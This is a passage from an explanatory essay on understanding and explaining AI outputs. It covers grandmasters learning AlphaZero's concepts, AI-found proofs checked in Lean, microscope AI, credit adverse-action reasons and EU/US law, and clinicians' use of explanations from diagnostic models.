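Another concept involved taking space on the board instead of winning back material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

### Whether practice could explain the gains

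If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a difference as large as that between 13 and 24 correct answers only about 4% of the time. But puzzles on the same concept are not independent, and the first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. The other three improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could easily be luck. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. They could have ruled this out by giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order.

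The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the kind of move AlphaZero plays. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may start to distrust the natural move in every puzzle. That player would have learned something from AlphaZero, but not a particular concept. This explanation is more plausible than ordinary practice, since a dozen puzzles should make little difference to someone who has solved many thousands. Training on random positions controlled for this kind of general learning in the student networks, but the protocol for the grandmasters had no such control.

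The players' scores may understate what they had learned. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

In the later journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it likely that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, but it doesn't show how much of what they learned was specific to the concepts. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas, although it is hard to judge how completely.

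### From chess to science

Been Kim, the study's senior researcher, accepts that the method doesn't carry over easily to science. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, she says that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems without being able to explain the method to colleagues. A chess player needs only to win, but if a biologist learned from examples to guess which proteins bind a drug and couldn't explain how, other biologists couldn't criticise her method or build on it.

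Science also lacks a good standard for checking what people learn from a model. In chess, AlphaZero's moves are a reasonable standard because it is so much stronger than any human. A scientist who learns to agree with a disease model may have learned the model's shortcuts, such as relying on markers at the edge of an X-ray, and her score would still rise. The method also needs sequences of moves that the system considered and rejected. A network that only predicts a protein's structure has no record of rejected alternatives, so researchers would need another way to find the concepts.

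### A proof that a computer has checked

Correctness is easier to establish in mathematics than anywhere else. People or AI systems can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, but nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in 2009 about functions that turn n bits into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose such a function p is a polynomial of degree d, so that each of its terms multiplies at most d bits together. The conjecture says that if p varies substantially from input to input, then at least one bit has a substantial influence on it:

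largest influence ≥ 1/poly(d),

where poly(d) is some fixed power of d, up to a constant. The number of bits doesn't appear in the bound. The average of 100 bits may look like a counterexample, since no bit can shift it by more than 0.01. But for random bits it nearly always stays close to 0.5, so it doesn't vary enough for the conjecture to apply.

The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could imitate the algorithm by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the answer hardly varies. For yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer would then not need exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one on most inputs.

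In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a conjecture about quantum computers. The proof gives an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, the system found a complete proof on the third day and improved it twice. The main step was a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing the inputs in a special way.

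Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had already written an exposition of the proof for other researchers.

They had some advantages. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that the company held the result back for several weeks, which gave it time to show the proof to specialists. A Russian news report, *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (2026), adds that a group at Stanford, where three of the four work, had proved a special case in August. Schut's team chose grandmasters for a similar reason. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn best what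 lies just beyond their present ability, and the strongest players are among the closest to AlphaZero's ideas.

### What mathematicians say about reading AI proofs

Other proofs from 2026 were harder for mathematicians to learn from. One settles a problem that the quantum information theorist Henry Yuen had partly solved in 2016, about how quickly players' chances of winning fall when they have to win many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, written in August, Yuen (2026) complains that the paper dwells on routine preparation and then introduces the decisive step as if it were obvious. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. He writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

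In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of them. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that proof since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI's help, because it cited irrelevant work and relied on a bizarre new construction.

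About three weeks later, she was giving talks on the proof. She had studied it with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In an abstract on Aaronson's blog, she offered other researchers her "mental map" of the proof. She had identified its main innovation, a new kind of code, and could explain where it fitted into a familiar type of argument. She had also found smaller ideas that might be useful elsewhere, including a trick for bounding probabilities. Yuen had been missing these insights, which Lean does not provide.

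So leading experts can come to understand an unreadable proof fairly quickly, at least when they spend nearly all their time on it. They can't do this for hundreds of results a month. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that settle a central problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. The proofs come with Lean certificates, which provide more verification than a journal would normally demand, but he says he understands little of the proofs so far.

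AI companies can make the work easier. Anthropic gave Virginia Williams and Josh Alman a model's key idea for two faster algorithms and paid them to write it up before anything appeared in public. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's approach leaves mathematicians racing to explain results for little credit, while Anthropic's lets a company choose who presents them. Researchers can also work through a model's results themselves. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way to connect all the points of a network at the lowest cost. They checked, simplified and clarified the algorithm before publishing it.

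### Whether it matters if nobody understands

Mario Krenn, who proposed the battery example of discovery without understanding, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks other tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

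*The Legibility Problem* focuses on whether people can use what AI systems discover. It warns that future systems may express their findings in concepts that don't match human ones, or write for other AI systems instead of for people. Useful discoveries could then go unused in a large volume of output that no laboratory or regulator can interpret. The essay proposes a "translation layer", including AI systems built to explain findings rather than make them, and new places to store the findings so that scientists can question them.

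The usual reply is that scientists already rely on things they don't understand. Doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes for decades without fully knowing how it works. The economist Noah Smith goes further in *A conversation with Claude*, on the blog Noahpinion. He suggests that scientists look for laws short enough to write down, but nature may also contain stable, useful patterns that are too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. He expects AI to find and use these patterns, but doubts that it will be able to explain them to us.

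Asimov Press answers that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. That is true, but a trial would have shown that the drug worked wherever the idea came from, so the essay's claim that nobody can deploy a discovery they can't interpret is too strong. Without understanding a result, though, people lose the ability to see what else it makes possible. Another Asimov Press essay, *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, whose four equations for electricity and magnetism implied waves that nobody had detected and that later made radio possible. A system that only predicted the existing measurements could have been perfectly accurate without leading anyone to radio.

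This shows that someone or something has to grasp the principle, but not that a person has to. Aaronson is confident that mathematicians who understood all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of them practical. He adds that this is a reason to keep people at the centre unless we are happy to let AI models understand and apply the results too. If models become good at that, the practical case for human understanding will weaken. Krenn's objection would remain, because a machine's understanding of the universe doesn't satisfy physicists who want to understand it themselves. People would also find it harder to notice when the machine had pursued the wrong question.

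### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

An older proposal, microscope AI, is to build AI systems solely so that people can learn from them. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested it, and Evan Hubinger described it under that name in 2019. Developers would train a network only to predict, researchers would study its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. A biologist might learn from a network how a disease works and design the drug herself, without asking an AI system to design or test one. The proposal is meant to be safer because a system that never acts in the world has fewer ways to do harm if its goals turn out to be wrong.

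The main difficulty is that people have to understand all the useful knowledge themselves. Researchers would need tools that recover most of the knowledge in a network in a form people can use, and current tools recover only fragments. In the AlphaZero study, some of the world's best players looked at carefully chosen examples of a few concepts and still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Researchers would also have to test whatever the tools recovered against real-world evidence.

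Even with good tools, the approach might not be competitive. A grandmaster who has learned from AlphaZero will still lose to it, and a company that lets its system act gets the benefit without waiting for anyone to learn. With the proofs of 2026, too, AI systems produced the results first and mathematicians tried to learn from them afterwards. Microscope AI would suit tasks that need thousands of fast decisions much less well than problems such as finding the cause of a disease, where a single insight is valuable and people can apply it themselves.

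## Credit decisions and the applicant's right to reasons

A refused borrower needs an explanation that is faithful to the lender's model, even if the model is wrong about her. If the model relied on a loan she never took out, she needs to know that. But the same refusal can have several faithful explanations, and the lender chooses which one she gets.

### What US lenders must disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Lawyers call these adverse actions, and the letter that gives the reasons is an adverse action notice.

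Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of Regulation B, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. In effect, the reasons must be faithful to the system. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

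Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to explain their decisions. The first was to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must give reasons are less likely to refuse people because of race or sex. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones, since a lender could otherwise hide a discriminatory refusal behind an innocuous reason. The second was to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve their records or correct mistakes in them.

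The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, clarified in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as any other lender. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that tick a reason on the bureau's sample form even when it doesn't match the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025).

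The circulars only explained existing law, so the duty to give reasons remains. Shanklin and colleagues report that a final rule in 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. The rule kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic and did not change the notice requirements. A lender that uses a neural network therefore still has to give true reasons, but it has less official guidance on how to find them.

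### How a bank might select the reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a detailed procedure, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default, p. They convert it to log-odds,

f = ln(p / (1 − p)),

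because credit models usually have a simpler form on that scale. They then choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the two applicants:

f(refused) − f(reference) = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K.

Each E is the contribution of one input or group of inputs, and the largest contributions become the reasons in the notice.

Nair and colleagues group strongly correlated inputs, such as two counts of overdue accounts. Switching only one of them to the reference value can create an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

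A test of the procedure used simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten inputs in five groups. The lender in the example refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant has a favourable profile, with each input at its 75th percentile, and a probability of default of 1.6%.

| Group of inputs | Contribution for an applicant with a 29% risk | Contribution for an applicant with an 86% risk |
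|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances owed | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization (share of available credit in use) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.48 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

A credit inquiry is a lender's check of someone's record, usually made because they have applied for credit. A notice with two reasons would list credit history and inquiries for the 29% applicant, and overdue accounts and credit history for the 86% applicant.

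Grouping the inputs changed the result for the 86% applicant. When Nair and colleagues scored the ten inputs separately, the two largest contributions came from measures of overdue accounts (1.85 and 1.71), ahead of credit history (1.57). A notice listing the top two reasons would have given nearly the same reason twice and left out her credit history.

Groups can also be too vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. If this group makes a large contribution, the lender can't tell whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant who wants to check her record for mistakes needs to know which. The lender can't solve this by adding up separate scores for the inputs, because a group's contribution is generally not the sum of its members' contributions.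 For the 86% applicant, the separate scores for overdue accounts add up to 4.55, but the group's contribution is 4.48.

### A notice that omits the most useful reason

Shanklin and colleagues accept that the Shapley calculation is a reasonable way to divide a difference in score, but question whether the largest shares are always the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds of default only when an applicant has both. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The applicant has all four problems, and the reference applicant has none.

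| Problem | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two problems would help more. Suppose the lender will approve the applicant only if her log-odds fall by at least 3.5. Reducing her utilization would be enough, but correcting either problem in the notice would not. If the high utilization is a mistake in her credit record, the notice gives her no reason to look for it.

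Ranking the problems by the last column would fix this notice but fail in other cases. The column counts the joint effect twice, so it adds up to 13.5 when the real difference is 9.5. It would also give two problems a score of zero if either one alone were enough for the full penalty, as with the two laboratory tests in the infection example.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the official interpretation doesn't settle how to treat joint effects, and that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain why those shares should determine what goes in the notice. They don't propose a replacement rule. A modest improvement would be to group inputs that interact strongly, as well as inputs that are correlated. "Short credit history combined with high utilization" would then have a contribution of 4 and come first. This problem was hard to see in the Wells Fargo case study, because the only interactions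 highlighted there were between inputs already in the same group.

### How the reference applicant changes the reasons

The reasons can change even when the model has no interactions. For a linear model, Nair and colleagues give the contribution of input k as

E_k = b_k (x_k of the refused applicant − x_k of the reference),

where b_k is the input's weight. The refused applicant's values and the weights are fixed, but the lender chooses the reference.

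Suppose a lender calculates a risk score of 0.04 × utilization (in per cent) − 0.2 × years of credit history, and approves anyone with a score of 0 or less. An applicant with 80% utilization and two years of history scores 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8, so the lender refuses her. It could explain the refusal by comparing her with any of these reference applicants, all of whom it would approve.

| Reference | Utilization and history | Contribution of utilization | Contribution of history | Main reason |
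|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of applicants who narrowly passed | 30%, 7 years | 2.0 | 1.0 | Utilization |
| Average of all applicants | 40%, 12 years | 1.6 | 2.0 | History |
| A very strong applicant | 10%, 20 years | 2.8 | 3.6 | History |
| The same applicant with lower utilization | 10%, 2 years | 2.8 | 0 | Utilization |

The official interpretation of Regulation B accepts comparing an applicant with either the average of applicants who narrowly passed or the average of all applicants. In this example, the two comparisons produce different main reasons.

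Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing applicants with a reference point close to the lender's cut-off. A notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how she fell short of the standard, rather than how she differs from an ideal customer.

In the Wells Fargo case study, the applicant with a 29% risk missed the 25% cut-off by only 0.22 in log-odds. The explanation, however, divides up a difference of 3.24, nearly all of it beyond the point where the lender would have approved her. Her three inquiries in the past year contributed about 1.0 of that difference, or about 0.34 each, since the model's response to inquiries was roughly linear. With one inquiry fewer, she would probably have qualified. The procedure would still list credit history as the first reason, though she can do little about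 that except wait.

Using the nearest approved profile has practical problems. Nair and colleagues point out that the cut-off boundary is an estimate, and that a lender may struggle to explain to its customers why it compared each of them with a different person. Which profile is nearest also depends on how the lender weighs a year of credit history against ten points of utilization. Comparing applicants with the average of those who narrowly passed avoids most of these problems because that average can be the same for everyone.

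### Choosing an explanation that suits the lender

A scientist who picks a misleading explanation mostly harms her own research, whereas a lender may benefit from one. The lender might prefer reasons that reveal little about its model and don't invite a complaint or suggest discrimination. Citing a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, Shanklin and colleagues raise the concern that because post-hoc explanations are ambiguous, providers can choose ones that are hard to contest.

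Under the linear formula, a lender could easily leave a reason for refusal out of its notices through its choice of comparison. Suppose the model also uses the applicant's neighbourhood, and living in a particular district adds 3 to her risk score. If the lender compares her with an approved applicant from the same district, that input is the same for both, so its contribution is zero. If the lender always chose comparisons this way, every figure would be correct for the chosen comparison, but the district would never appear in a notice, however many people the model refused because of it.

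A lender that deliberately chose a reference point to keep a principal reason off the notice would arguably break the rule against leaving one out. But the applicant sees only the notice, so she can't recalculate the inputs' contributions with a different reference point. The lender can also choose how to group the inputs, which explanation method to use and, if several models are equally accurate, which model to explain.

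The obvious safeguard is to require lenders to settle these choices before they see any applications, apply them to every applicant and record the justification. An examiner with access to the model could then try other references and check whether the stated reasons had left out an important factor. This would stop a lender from adjusting the method after seeing the reasons it produced, though it wouldn't establish a single correct set of reasons.

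### Models that are interpretable from the start

Some researchers think lenders should avoid the problem by not using opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, because a separate explanation can be wrong about the model.

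In a scorecard that adds up points, the inputs don't interact, so there is no joint effect to divide among them. Anyone with the points table and a reference can work out each input's contribution by hand. But the lender still has to choose the reference, and the four references above led to conflicting reasons even for a model with only two weights. A transparent model therefore makes a self-serving explanation easier to detect but doesn't prevent one.

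For a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin and her colleagues built a model that adds up separate sub-scores, and they reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the credit data. They were answering the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate. Accuracy matters to borrowers too, because a worse model leads lenders to refuse more people who would have repaid.

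Nair and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with one constrained to be monotone in six inputs, so that more overdue accounts, for instance, could never lower the estimated risk. On 5,000 test cases, the constrained network had an AUROC of 0.797 and the ordinary one 0.787, although the ordinary network had fitted the training data slightly better. The constraint evidently did not reduce performance in this test. But the difference is small, and the data were simulated to behave like real credit records, so the constraints may have matched patterns that the researchers had built in. The constrained network also still needed Shapley values to explain it.

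Monotonicity is valuable in a credit model even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A model without it could penalise an applicant for having fewer missed payments, and a faithful notice would have to give a reason that makes no sense to her.

Nair and colleagues also want the estimated risk to change smoothly with each input. This counts against many traditional scorecards, which sort incomes or ages into bands. Two almost identical applicants on either side of a band's edge can receive different scores, which is hard to justify to the one with the worse score. Smoothness seems a weaker requirement than monotonicity, since any lender with a fixed cut-off will treat some nearly identical applicants differently, however smooth its model is.

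### The European Court of Justice on automated credit scores

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an automated decision about them. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her creditworthiness too low. One Austrian court found that the agency had not given her enough information, and another asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required the agency to do.

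The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that complex formulas or a full account of every step wouldn't be either. She needs an explanation of her own case that lets her check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful.

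The court also suggested telling people the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation would help the applicant whose notice left out utilization, because it could tell her what she most needs to know, that the lender would have approved her with lower utilization. But the court said only that such information could be appropriate, so it isn't compulsory in every case. Lenders would also have some choice about which counterfactual to give. In the linear example, the applicant would qualify by reducing her utilization to 10%, by waiting 14 years, or by many combinations of the two.

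Credit agencies often argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, an agency that argues this must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude her right whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure could make self-serving explanations easier to catch, because someone other than the lender may get to examine the model.

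An earlier ruling by the court, from 2023, determines who has to explain a credit decision. It concerned the German agency SCHUFA, which sells credit scores but doesn't grant loans. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU decides use automatically generated scoring values*, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a company relies on it and in practice refuses the person as a result. An agency therefore can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by saying that the lender made the final choice.

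### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. A person affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect fraud.

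| | US adverse action notice | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The lender | The organisation that made the automated decision, possibly a credit agency | The organisation that used the AI system |
| What it explains | The principal reasons | Which personal data it used, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Whether it covers a decision by a loan officer | Yes | Usually not, unless an automated score in effect decided the case | Yes, if the officer relied on the system's output |

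Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should therefore mainly extend that right to decisions in which a loan officer considers an AI system's output but makes the final choice. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The wording of Article 86 doesn't include that requirement or mention counterfactuals.

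Formally, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but a delay to related rules makes this less clear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't list it among the exceptions.

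A borrower may still be unable to use Article 86. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet. The borrower could reply that Article 86 refers only to the list of systems, which already exists. But the July regulation also changed the rules for existing systems. If a high-risk system is in use before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to the lender using it only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts today's credit models from Article 86 until at least December 2027, and for longer if lenders keep using them without significant design changes.

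For now, a refused borrower in the EU is probably better off relying on the GDPR and the ruling in the Austrian case. That could change too. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the legislative package that produced the July regulation also contains proposed amendments to the GDPR, which the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating.

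## Medicine and the clinician's need to check a recommendation

A clinician needs an explanation before she decides whether to accept an AI system's advice about the patient in front of her, whereas a refused borrower reads the lender's reasons after the decision. She can't spend months testing the advice, as scientists can with the proposed link between DNA fragments and Alzheimer's. But she may have information the system lacks, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug yesterday, and an explanation could help her judge whether that matters.

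### When overruling the system helps

Suppose an AI system decides whether moles are cancerous and is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases, it gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a dermatologist rejects 40 of the wrong answers but also 45 of the right ones, she does slightly worse than if she had followed every answer. For a yes-or-no question and a system that is right with probability p, overruling it improves on always following it only if

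P(reject | wrong) / P(reject | right) > p / (1 − p).

The clinician has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when p is 0.9, and more than 99 times as likely when p is 0.99.

Explanations could raise a clinician's accuracy in two ways. They could help her spot the system's mistakes, or they could persuade her to follow its recommendations more often, which helps if the system is more accurate than she is. Only the first involves checking the recommendations, and a study that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish between the two.

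### What US regulators mean by the basis of a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption.

The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments. It must work with medical information such as a test result or a clinical guideline. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

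To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which inputs it needs and why those inputs are relevant. Developers should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. The software should also point out problems in an individual patient's case, such as missing or unexpected data.

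The "basis" is therefore mostly the inputs, the validation and the medical evidence, not the model's computation. A developer who supplied a perfectly faithful feature attribution but no validation results would not meet these recommendations. The FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. If the software follows a guideline, such an explanation describes its computation, but it's much less clear what would count for a neural network. The law firm Covington complains that the FDA doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the conditions.

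In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the last condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts whether she will have a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it as a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. According to Covington, the 2022 version of the guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under a different condition, and the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

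In effect, a clinician's review can replace the regulator's only when she has time for it and the information is of a kind she can assess. No explanation, however good, can exempt software that reads X-rays or photographs of skin from the regulator's review. Most experiments on explanations in medicine involve this kind of software.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that doctors should not have trusted them, because they relied on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease.

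The team trained networks in the same way as the earlier groups. The images of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection, mostly cropped from scientific publications, while the images of other patients came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore score well by recognising where an image came from. The AUROC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but fell to 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The team expected better results from a second dataset, in which all the images came from one region, but the AUROC of networks trained on it fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70.

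Saliency maps suggested what the networks were using. They often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suggestion by swapping the letters between images. In one example, giving a COVID-19 image the letter from a negative image lowered the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280. Across their tests, swapping the letters had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. They also trained a separate network to make negative images look positive. It altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, which shows that networks can learn real signs of the disease, but it also added and removed letters.

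The models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Janizek added that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many. The explanations worked for researchers who could compare many images and run follow-up experiments. A doctor with one patient has a single heat map, which may happen to highlight the lungs and make a flawed model look sound.

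### When the heat map covers the right place

Some shortcuts lie inside the region a doctor would examine anyway. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the trapped air out. A network trained on hospital X-rays can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does well on patients already diagnosed and treated, and worse on those who still need a diagnosis. In experiments on two large public datasets, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell when the test left out images with drains.

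A heat map that highlights a drain may look reassuring because the drain runs through the chest. The map shows which part of the image the network used, but not what it used there. A highlighted patch could mean that the network relied on the edge of the lung, the drain, or the general brightness of that area. Researchers can check whether it relied on the drain by testing it on patients without drains, but only if they already suspect that drains matter.

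Explanations that name a model's inputs are easier to criticise. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. A priest's visit was one of its strong predictors. A doctor would see that the visit doesn't cause the death, and that the model could go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. But she still wouldn't know whether to reject a particular prediction, because where the pattern holds, a priest's visit is a sign that somebody expects the patient to die.

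### Three experiments on diagnosis

Researchers can measure whether explanations help clinicians by comparing AI advice alone with the same advice plus an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged why patients had respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025). The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a third experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans.

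| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | With AI advice | With AI advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard AI (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased AI (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma (Chanda and colleagues) | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Explanations raised average accuracy every time, but by only 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The gain for the neurosurgeons was not statistically significant.

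The biased AI in the second row provides the most direct test of whether explanations let clinicians catch mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to see predictions with or without heat maps. Each clinician saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

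The heat maps for that model highlighted bones, whose density reveals a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Although this exposed the fault, clinicians' accuracy still fell well below what they achieved without AI. The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would remain.

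According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour thinks part of the problem is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. A coloured patch over the ribs doesn't show that the model is relying on age. The clinician has to notice that the patch is in the wrong place, work out what the model might be inferring from bone, and then decide to ignore a confident prediction. A plain statement that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

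### What the dermatologists gained

The melanoma experiment used explanations much closer to the way doctors talk. The system named a characteristic that dermatologists recognise, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, and marked where it appeared. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them showing melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with explanations added.

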